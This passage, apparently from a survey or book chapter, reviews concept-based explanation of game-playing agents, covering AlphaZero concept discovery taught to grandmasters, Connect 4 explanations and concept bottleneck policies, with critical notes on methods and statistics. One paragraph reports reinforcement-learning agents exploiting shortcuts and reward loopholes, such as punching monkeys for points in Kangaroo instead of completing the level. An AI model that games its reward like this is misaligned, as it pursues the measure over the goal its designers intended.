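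Das and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. Their data don't establish that, because they report the ratings by group and don't compare each person's rating with their score. People may also have agreed out of politeness, or because the question suggested that the demonstration had helped. Some may have felt more at ease with the controls after eight games, an improvement that the score doesn't measure.

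### Learning the game or understanding the agent

The studies tested people within minutes of the demonstration. A player who has just read "blocks the opponent from a win" a dozen times will look out for threats in the next game, but may not do so a week later. A second test after a few days would show whether people had learned the concept or were only following a recent reminder. Whether the learning lasts matters more here than it would for explanations that stay on the screen, because Das and colleagues present theirs as a teaching tool.

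It's also unclear whether people needed to see the agent's moves explained. A short list of tips could cover the five Connect 4 concepts: win if you can, block threats, build threes and take the centre. None of the groups received such a list. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from knowing basic strategy, not from connecting it with particular moves. The Lunar Lander results suggest that timing may matter, because the successful explanations singled out the concept that was important at that moment, but the study didn't test this separately.

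Participants never had to predict the agent's next move, identify its mistakes or judge when to rely on it. The researchers didn't tell them that the expert was an AI agent, so that their attitudes to AI wouldn't influence the results. This was a reasonable precaution for a study of learning, but it means that participants were learning from an apparent expert player, and their scores are evidence about how well they understood the game.

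After the demonstration, the researchers could easily have shown participants new boards without explanations and asked which column the agent would choose. Some boards should offer two sensible moves, such as a block and an open three, so that participants need to know this particular agent's preferences as well as general strategy. Without such a prediction test, the better Connect 4 scores can't show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent.

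## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to a network and to grandmasters

Das and colleagues took their Connect 4 concepts from a human analysis of the game and taught them to novices in words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The players found AlphaZero's solution to 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its play, and to 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. With so few players and no comparison group, it's hard to tell whether they learned the particular concepts or only became familiar with this kind of puzzle.

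### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, a second component, *Monte Carlo tree search*, uses the network to explore possible continuations and revise those probabilities.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that chess players use. For each concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple linear model that predicts the concept from the activations at one layer, much as Kim and colleagues had done with stripes. One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Another was the material score, which the chess program Stockfish calculates from the pieces each side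 has left.

The probes predicted many of these concepts well. In many cases, their accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. After about 128,000 steps, these estimates were close to the piece values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight.

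A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The study also didn't examine AlphaZero's search. Its most suggestive result is that probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the second half may compute something that the list of human concepts didn't cover. Late in training, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers. Schut and colleagues looked in those layers for concepts that people don't have yet.

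### Comparing the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector in AlphaZero's activations. A concept has to help someone solve a task, but it doesn't need a name, and people may not understand it at first. The other definitions so far start instead from properties that people already recognise.

The researchers wanted concepts that explain a plan, not just a single position. For a given position, AlphaZero's search tree contains the line of play it prefers and many that it considers worse. AlphaZero might prefer a line because it brings about something that the worse line doesn't, such as more active pieces. If so, some direction in the activations should score higher along the preferred line. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves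 of the worse line. The concept vector $v$ solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the lines and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising this sum makes the vector *sparse*, which means that most entries are zero, so that the concept contains little irrelevant information. Taken literally, the formula has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros meets every condition. A working version has to require some positive gap between the two sides.

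Here is an invented example with a gap of 1 and a layer that has only two activations:

| Moves played | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |

The three conditions are $2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$, $2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$ and $3v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$. Adding the first two gives $4v_1 \ge 2$, so $v_1$ must be at least 0.5. The smallest vector that meets all three conditions is (0.5, 0). The second activation gets no weight because it is sometimes higher and sometimes lower in the preferred line.

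A real layer can have 16,384 activations, so countless vectors can fit a single pair of lines by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse lines that branch off from the preferred line after one or more moves. If one of these adds a difference of (1, 2) to the example, the vector (0.5, 0) produces a gap of only 0.5 there and no longer qualifies. The smallest vector that meets all four conditions is then (0.6, 0.2).

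For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts in the search, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also tested the method on known chess concepts, using labelled examples, and report that it found good vectors from little data. The method can miss concepts that aren't linear directions, and it assumes that one concept motivates each plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several.

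To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% in games between the two. They chose the layers by comparing activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They took the extra directions as evidence of knowledge that human games lack. The difference might also arise because the network trained only on AlphaZero's games and may encode familiar kinds of position in more detail.

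### Can another network learn from the examples?

Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or represented something already known. Schut and colleagues first filtered the vectors by *teachability*, or whether a vector could help a weaker network. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions where the vector scores higher along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a worse one. They split these at random into a training set and a test set.

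The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training adjusted the student's move probabilities $\pi_s$ towards the teacher's, $\pi_t$, by minimising

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big)$$

over the training positions $x$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. If a position has two moves to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a student with 0.2 and 0.8 has a divergence of about 1.15. A student that has moved to 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of only 0.04. After training, the researchers counted how often student and teacher preferred the same move on the test positions.

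A student might improve only because a much stronger player is correcting it, so Schut and colleagues also trained students with the same teacher on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did clearly better than those students on new prototypes of that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Much of that speedup comes from the teacher, whose answers already contain the results of the longer training.

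Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training for chess in general, and it's unclear how much of the gain came from the specific concept. Testing students on one concept after training them on another's prototypes would separate the general benefit from the concept-specific one.

The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% overlap rule. Many vectors may therefore have been removed because the earlier network already knew the moves, rather than because it failed to learn them.

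This is the only part of the study in which a concept helped a machine learn, and it helped the student network, not AlphaZero, whose play the concept was supposed to explain. The student never received the concept vector, which served only to select the positions. In that respect, the method is closer to a teacher choosing exercises than to Lampinen and colleagues' training, in which agents had to predict explanations of their own situation.

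### Is the concept new to people?

The second filter, *novelty*, compared each remaining vector with human and AlphaZero games. From the activations for each set of games, the researchers calculated the main directions of variation, $u_1^h, u_2^h, \dots$ for human games and $u_1^a, u_2^a, \dots$ for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

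$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

Suppose the concept's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). With one direction from each set, the human games can reproduce only the 0.6 component, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's games reproduce the 0.8 component and leave an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is positive because AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

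Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion about what is new in chess. But a positive score can be very small, and the score measures which positions and plans occur in grandmasters' games, not exactly what grandmasters know. They may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues say that a new concept may combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar setting.

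### Four grandmasters and about 25 puzzles each

The four participants were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and held, or had held, world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were assigned at random to the first or third phase.

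The paper says that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this apparently counts the puzzles from the first phase again in the second. Going by the results, three players tried to solve 24 different puzzles and the fourth 31:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
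| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

For the fourth player, the paper reports an improvement of 6%, but the counts give 9 percentage points. All four players improved, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of this even if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time.

Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, but the smallest standard error consistent with the published counts and average is 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the roughly seven implied by the reported error. Whether it is significant depends on the results for each concept, which the paper doesn't give. The calculation also treats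 the 13 concepts as independent, although only four people supplied the answers.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. Few players at this level are available to recruit, and each puzzle takes them a long time. The researchers also gave each player different concepts in order to test more of them. As a result, it is impossible to tell whether a poor result came from a hard concept or from a player having a bad day.

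### A bishop's detour

The puzzles for one concept show what the players had to learn. In one of them, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps it control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 first. Black advances a pawn to h6 to attack it, and the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved to h6, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

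In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. One idea behind it is to advance and sacrifice a pawn next to White's own king, contrary to the usual advice to keep the king safe. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but got two of four puzzles on the concept right after studying AlphaZero's lines, up from none of four before.

It isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and limit the opponent's plans, but this could describe many good moves. They admit that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. They also compared this concept's vector with those of familiar concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't explain how the concept differs from the familiar ones.

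The players mostly liked what they saw. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and one move "not natural". They also found the puzzles hard, and one player found an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. These comments make it more plausible that the concepts were unfamiliar to the players, but they don't show whether a player could recognise the same concept in another position, for which the scores are better evidence.

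### Other reasons for the improvement

The grandmasters may have learned something broader than the concepts. The puzzle selection favoured positions that even strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about, and in the examples the natural move is wrong. After seeing a dozen such solutions, a player might distrust the first move that comes to mind and look for a quiet one, which would help with any puzzle in the set. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider top players less susceptible to it, because they routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. Still, the player who solved none of the first 12 puzzles improved most, and would have had the most to gain from a general hint.

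A comparison group could have settled much of this by studying AlphaZero's lines in random positions, or in positions for other concepts, before trying the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues made the random-position comparison for the student network but not for people. Players can learn from superhuman programs without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues reporting that human Go players improved after the program AlphaGo introduced unconventional strategies. The grandmasters might have learned as much from any well-chosen selection of AlphaZero's moves.

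Another problem is that a solution counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's move is usually a sensible standard because it is much stronger than the players, but in some positions several moves are equally good. McGrath and colleagues give an example from the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, where experts consider two replies about equally good. Of four separately trained AlphaZero networks, two gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave nearly as much to the alternative. A grandmaster could choose a good move in such a position and get no credit. Excluding lines with similar values makes this less likely in the puzzles but doesn't rule it out.

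The best move for AlphaZero may also be a poor choice for a person. A queen sacrifice that works only if followed by many exact moves is dangerous for a player who can't find them. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards, or whether they found better moves in ordinary positions.

Agreement with AlphaZero is more relevant evidence about understanding an agent than the Connect 4 scores in State2Explanation, because agreement depends on what AlphaZero itself would do. The players also had to summarise their thinking at each stage. But they were asked to find the best move, not to predict what AlphaZero would play in positions where it errs.

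### Learning without words

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's continuations, with no verbal explanations and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues chose this format because chess players are used to learning from puzzles, and a written description could be wrong or reduce a new idea to familiar ones. Grandmasters can often work out the reason for a move from the continuation. The novices in the Connect 4 study probably couldn't, since watching an expert's moves without explanations didn't improve their scores.

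However, nobody knows what the players learned from the examples. A player might have noticed a pattern that the puzzles happened to share, such as a slow queen move, and ignored whatever the vector represents. Researchers could test this by mixing the prototypes of several concepts and asking players to sort them. If the players' groups matched those defined by the vectors, the players would have learned a distinction that AlphaZero's network also makes, even if they couldn't put it into words.

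The vector may select instructive positions even if it is only correlated with the real cause of AlphaZero's choices, so its usefulness for teaching doesn't establish its fidelity. Researchers could test whether AlphaZero's moves depend on the concept by changing its activations along the vector and checking whether the moves change.

### Other programs, other positions and concepts with names

Schut and colleagues could not release AlphaZero's code or games, which limits what outsiders can check. They did publish the puzzles, so other researchers could give them to other strong players and include the comparison group that the original study lacked.

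*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The paper's version favours features that distinguish good lines of play from worse ones, and it can find many candidate concepts at once instead of solving a separate problem for each.

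*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions. The network it studies plays standard chess at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2,750, but plays closer to an amateur in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That network isn't AlphaZero and plays without search, so AlphaZero's concepts may generalise better. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a concept applies when the pieces are arranged in unfamiliar ways.

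The most recent extension, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), gives the concepts names. It also contrasts what follows a good move with what follows a weaker one, but it compares the boards instead of looking inside the engine. A language model writes each concept, or *motif*, as a short program that outputs true or false for a position. The motif should be true in positions where Stockfish's best move has preserved an advantage and false where a weaker move has lost it. Each motif is also tested on *nearby negatives*, positions in which the player chose the best move but made a mistake later. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two groups by chance, but it is probably true of the nearby negatives as well, so it does little to explain why one side is better.

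A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, with eight new positions in each. Language models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17 when they proposed motifs directly, and between 0.17 and 0.30 with Press and Golubev's method, which first collects motifs that are more common in winning than in losing positions. Both ranges are below the average of about 0.35 that random guessing would achieve. Motifs can do worse than chance because they often give the same answer for all the similar boards in a test, and then score zero. Two of the directly proposed motifs scored 0.875, so even direct prompting occasionally produces an idea that carries over to new positions.

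Fifteen titled chess players then compared explanations from the two approaches and preferred the new method's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. The players didn't have to solve new positions afterwards, so it's unknown from this study whether named motifs teach strong players more than AlphaZero's unnamed examples did.

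## Agents that must decide through named concepts

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts after training, so they couldn't be sure that its moves depended on the concepts they found. A *concept bottleneck policy* has this dependence by design, because it first predicts named concepts from the state and then chooses an action from those predictions. When the concepts covered what the task required, such policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones in games and simple robot tasks, and sometimes more. A user could also correct a wrong prediction while the agent is acting, although the main studies used programs to make the corrections.

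### From the board to concepts to a move

Koh and colleagues' two-part model for x-rays carries over directly to policies:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

Here $g$ predicts the concepts and $f$ chooses the action from them. In Connect 4, the concepts might include "opponent threatens to win in column 6" and "agent can win at once". If the first is true and the second false, $f$ plays column 6. If $g$ wrongly marks the first as false, the agent might play in the centre and lose. In a concept intervention, someone who notices the error sets the concept to "true", and $f$ chooses again.

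Lampinen and colleagues' agents also learned to describe their situation, but the description was a side output that the agent could ignore when it acted. The same is true of agents that use visual concepts as training targets without a bottleneck. Here $f$ receives only the concepts, so a missing concept can ruin the policy. With only the two concepts above, the agent would have no basis for choosing a column in a quiet position.

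The usual training loss has the same form as Lampinen and colleagues', except that the explanation loss is replaced by a term $L_C$, which penalizes errors in the predicted concepts. Computing $L_C$ requires the correct concepts for every state the agent visits in training, and there can be millions.

### Robots that play tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained concept bottleneck policies for teams of robots. One team tries to reach a goal and the other defends it. A robot can remove an opponent from the game by "tagging" it at close range while facing it. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers approached along the left or right side or moved at random.

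Each defender predicted five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was in range, which strategy the attackers were using, which opponent to pursue, and the angle and distance to each opponent. The table shows how often the defenders won. For the last column, a program corrected every wrong prediction at every step.

| Game | No concepts | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
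| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 78% | 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the concepts helped a great deal. But the researchers had designed them to contain the information a defender needs. The policy without concepts got no such help and learned to drive in circles while tagging constantly. A fairer comparison would have included a third policy trained to predict the same concepts as a side output. That would show how much of the gain came from the extra information in training and how much from the bottleneck.

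The bottleneck policy's performance depended heavily on the choice of concepts. Without the angles and distances, it won only 23% of the simulated two-against-two games. Zabounidis and colleagues also tried adding a *residual*, a set of extra units that pass on information the concepts leave out. This raised the win rate without the angles and distances to 51%, but results varied widely between training runs. A policy with a residual is also harder to interpret, because its actions may depend on the unnamed units.

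On real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones, the policy misjudged the attackers' strategy 53% of the time, compared with 67% for random guessing among three equally likely strategies. Correcting the concepts raised the win rate from 25% to 95%, though each policy played only 20 real games. The fault therefore lay in the predicted concepts, because $f$ still worked well on real robots when it received correct ones. The result is less convincing as a model of human help, because a program could compute angles and distances from the robots' measured positions every time, and nobody would need to correct them.

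Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting only angles and distances won 80% of the real games, but also correcting range and target reduced this to 60%. The drop could be chance, because there were so few games. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the additional corrections made the policy worse at predicting the attackers' strategy.

The researchers also forced concepts to take particular values in simulation. When they set "in range" to true, the robots tagged far more often. When they set the strategy to "left", the defenders moved to that side. These fidelity tests show that each concept influences the robots in a way that fits its name.

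During training, a program supplied the correct concepts for all 10 million steps. The method needed no human labelling, but only because the simulator contained this information.

### Finding and removing a shortcut in Pong

Many games depend on how objects relate to each other. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses several bottlenecks in a row. Its agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because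 it is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

In Pong, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. Ordinary deep networks had learned a similar shortcut. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps for the deep networks did not expose this shortcut, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

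Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. This is good evidence that concepts can help people understand an agent, because the explanation led to a prediction that a separate test confirmed. But the researchers who read the tree had designed the agent themselves, and they ran no test with other users.

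The effect on reward is harder to judge. Across nine Atari games, guided SCoBots scored at least as well as deep networks and slightly better in five. The researchers had guided them by removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. The deep networks received neither kind of guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. In the skiing game, unguided SCoBots and deep networks both scored worse than random play, while guided SCoBots reached human scores. In Kangaroo, agents collected points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue a young kangaroo. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo led the guided agents to complete the level.

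SCoBots needed no labeled images because the objects came from the game's memory. To imitate a less accurate source, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. The neural-network version of the agent still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaced the memory data with components trained without labels.

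### From millions of labels to a few hundred

Outside games, concepts often can't be read from the program's memory, so someone has to look at each state and record them. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained a policy like that of Zabounidis and colleagues on five tasks, using between 1 million and 15 million labelled states. Their method, also called LICORICE, needed between 300 and 5,000.

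LICORICE alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. The current policy first plays and collects states. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so the method keeps only a random 2% or 10% of them. Five separate networks then predict the concepts, and the method requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. For a concept with several possible values, the disagreement is

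$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{\text{number of networks that predict } c}{5}$$

If three networks predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, the disagreement is 0 and a label would probably add little. Once $g$ has learned from the new labels, it stays fixed while $f$ learns to act. The improved policy then reaches new kinds of states, and the cycle repeats.

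The table shows the average reward as a percentage of what an agent earned when it received the correct concepts directly. The agent has to balance a pole on a cart in CartPole, fetch a key and open a door in DoorKey, and avoid moving balls in DynamicObstacles.

| Task | States labelled by LICORICE | Reward with correct labels | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | States labelled without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
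| CartPole | 500 | 100% | 6% | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 83% | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 88% | 1 million |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 22% | 15 million |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 13% | 10 million |

Using fewer labels barely reduced reward. Simpler methods that used the same number of labels did much worse on some tasks. In CartPole, the best of them reached only 36%.

Even a few hundred labelled states can mean a lot of work. Each label covers every concept in the state, so 300 states with 12 concepts in DoorKey require 3,600 entries. Pong requires 35,000, including quantities a person couldn't judge by eye, such as the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes). The correct labels came from the games' code and memory, although Ye and colleagues describe them as perfect human annotation. The experiments therefore don't show how long people would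 take to label the states or how their errors would affect the agent.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, label the images. It got 30% of the concept values wrong in DoorKey and 82% in Boxing. In CartPole and Pong, it had to estimate speeds from several frames. These results date from 2024, and newer models may label such images much more accurately.

Another approach starts with a policy that already works. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) train a concept-based policy to imitate an existing one, a process called *distillation*. The concepts explain the new policy's actions, but they explain the original policy only to the extent that both policies choose the same actions for the same reasons.

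### Which concepts does the agent need?

In all these systems, people decided which concepts the agent would use. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automated this choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method picks a limited number of yes-or-no concepts from a larger list.

The idea is that a concept is *decision-relevant* if the agent would confuse states that call for different actions without it. To measure how different two states are, Raman and colleagues compare the values of each action in both and take the largest gap:

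$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \rvert$$

The policy cannot distinguish between two states that have the same concepts. The *abstraction error* $\epsilon$ is the largest gap $D_{s,s'}$ between any two such states. It is zero if each action has the same value in both states of every such pair.

Raman and colleagues apply a 2016 theorem to show that a small abstraction error limits the loss from using concepts. If $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value of a state and $V_c(s)$ the value achieved by the best policy based on the concepts, then

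$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

### Four states and two possible concepts

The paper's example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. In each state, the agent can stay or move one place left or right. It earns 1 point for each step that starts in state 1 or 3 and 0 points for any other step. It may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three".

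Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. These assumptions reproduce the paper's results. The best plan is to stay in an odd state forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent in an even state should move to an odd one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

With the parity concept, the agent can follow this plan exactly by moving when the number is even and staying when it is odd. Its average value is 9.5.

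With the other concept, it can recognise only state 3. States 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so it has to take the same action in all of them. Its best policy is to stay in state 3 and otherwise keep moving in one direction, for example to the right:

| State | Best value of staying | Best value of moving | Achieved with parity | Achieved with "divisible by three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
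| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The agent can't tell state 1 from state 2, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay. Its largest loss is in state 1, at 10 − 9.1 = 0.9.

The abstraction errors rank the two concepts correctly. Parity confuses only states with identical action values, so its error is 0 and the bound correctly predicts no loss. "Divisible by three" confuses states 1 and 2, where the values of staying differ by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The bound is then

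$$\frac{2 \times 1.9}{(1-0.9)^2} = 380$$

The true loss is at most 0.9, so the bound is more than 400 times too high. It is also useless as a guarantee, since no policy in this task can lose more than 10. The bound would guarantee a loss below 10 only if the abstraction error were below 0.05. The problem gets worse for tasks with longer horizons, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the formula multiplies the abstraction error by 20,000.

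### The selection algorithm

Raman and colleagues' algorithm, *Decision-Relevant Selection* (DRS), looks for concepts that keep important pairs of states apart. Let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if at least one chosen concept differs between states $s$ and $s'$, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm minimises

$$\sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'})$$

while choosing at most $k$ concepts. Only pairs that the policy would confuse add to the sum. In the ring, parity separates every pair with different values, so its sum is 0. "Divisible by three" leaves state 1 confused with states 2 and 4, which adds 1.9 twice for a sum of 3.8. DRS would therefore choose parity.

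The algorithm also requires the concepts to separate a minimum share of the state pairs in which the best actions differ. A further priority rule counts a pair as separated only if every pair with a larger gap is separated too. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error if it applies the priority rule and sets the minimum share to zero. The proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, where they set the minimum share to 75% and dropped the priority rule because it was too strict.

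DRS also needs estimates of the action values, so someone first has to train an ordinary agent to get them. If each estimate is off by at most $\delta$, the abstraction error of the chosen set rises by at most $4\delta$. The selection itself took less than ten minutes in every experiment.

A second version, DRS-log, accounts for mistakes in predicting concepts. When a concept differs between two states, its predicted values also differ if both predictions are right or both are wrong. With 95% accuracy and independent errors, the chance of this is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. At 85% accuracy it falls to 0.745, so DRS-log gives less weight to concepts that are hard to predict.

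### Results with and without corrections

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, Pong, Boxing, a key-and-door task in MiniGrid, and a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes. They used it to select a quarter of the available concepts and compared it with three other methods: selecting concepts at random, preferring concepts that were true about half the time, and preferring concepts that best accounted for differences in action values. The table shows how far DRS scored above the best of these three, as a percentage of that method's score.

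| Task | Correct concepts | Imperfect predictions, half of them corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | DRS did poorly | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | 44% | Not tested |

When predictions were imperfect and uncorrected, both versions of DRS outperformed the other methods by at least 58% in CartPole and were the best or close to it in the other three games. These results support the method, although its lead was small in Boxing and its results in Pong were mixed.

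To test corrections, the researchers weakened most of the agents by cutting their training short. A program then made a random half of the concepts perfectly accurate. DRS had the highest reward after the corrections, but it also had the highest reward before them, so its lead doesn't show that corrections helped it more. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts improved DRS's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters improved it by 30%.

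The paper also proves that a concept set with a lower abstraction error does better at any level of correction. But the proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it takes as given that a lower error always means a higher reward when concepts are correct, and that better concept accuracy never changes which set does better.

Choosing fewer concepts is meant to make a policy easier to understand. A quarter of the list is three concepts in CartPole but 57 of 228 in Pong, well above Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32. Many of the 57 would be thresholds on the same quantity, such as the ball's speed, which may make them easier to read. Raman and colleagues didn't test this with people.

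In a separate test on bird photographs, DRS selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers usually pick by hand. But the rival method that favored concepts true about half the time also selected them, so this result is no evidence for decision relevance.

### Overriding concepts that have no names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does without concept names as well as labels. It takes an agent trained to play Go on a 7×7 board and sorts its internal activations into 64 clusters. A new policy then receives only the number of the current position's cluster. Pravetz calls the clusters concepts, but nobody has established what they mean, so they don't meet the usual requirement that concepts be understandable to people.

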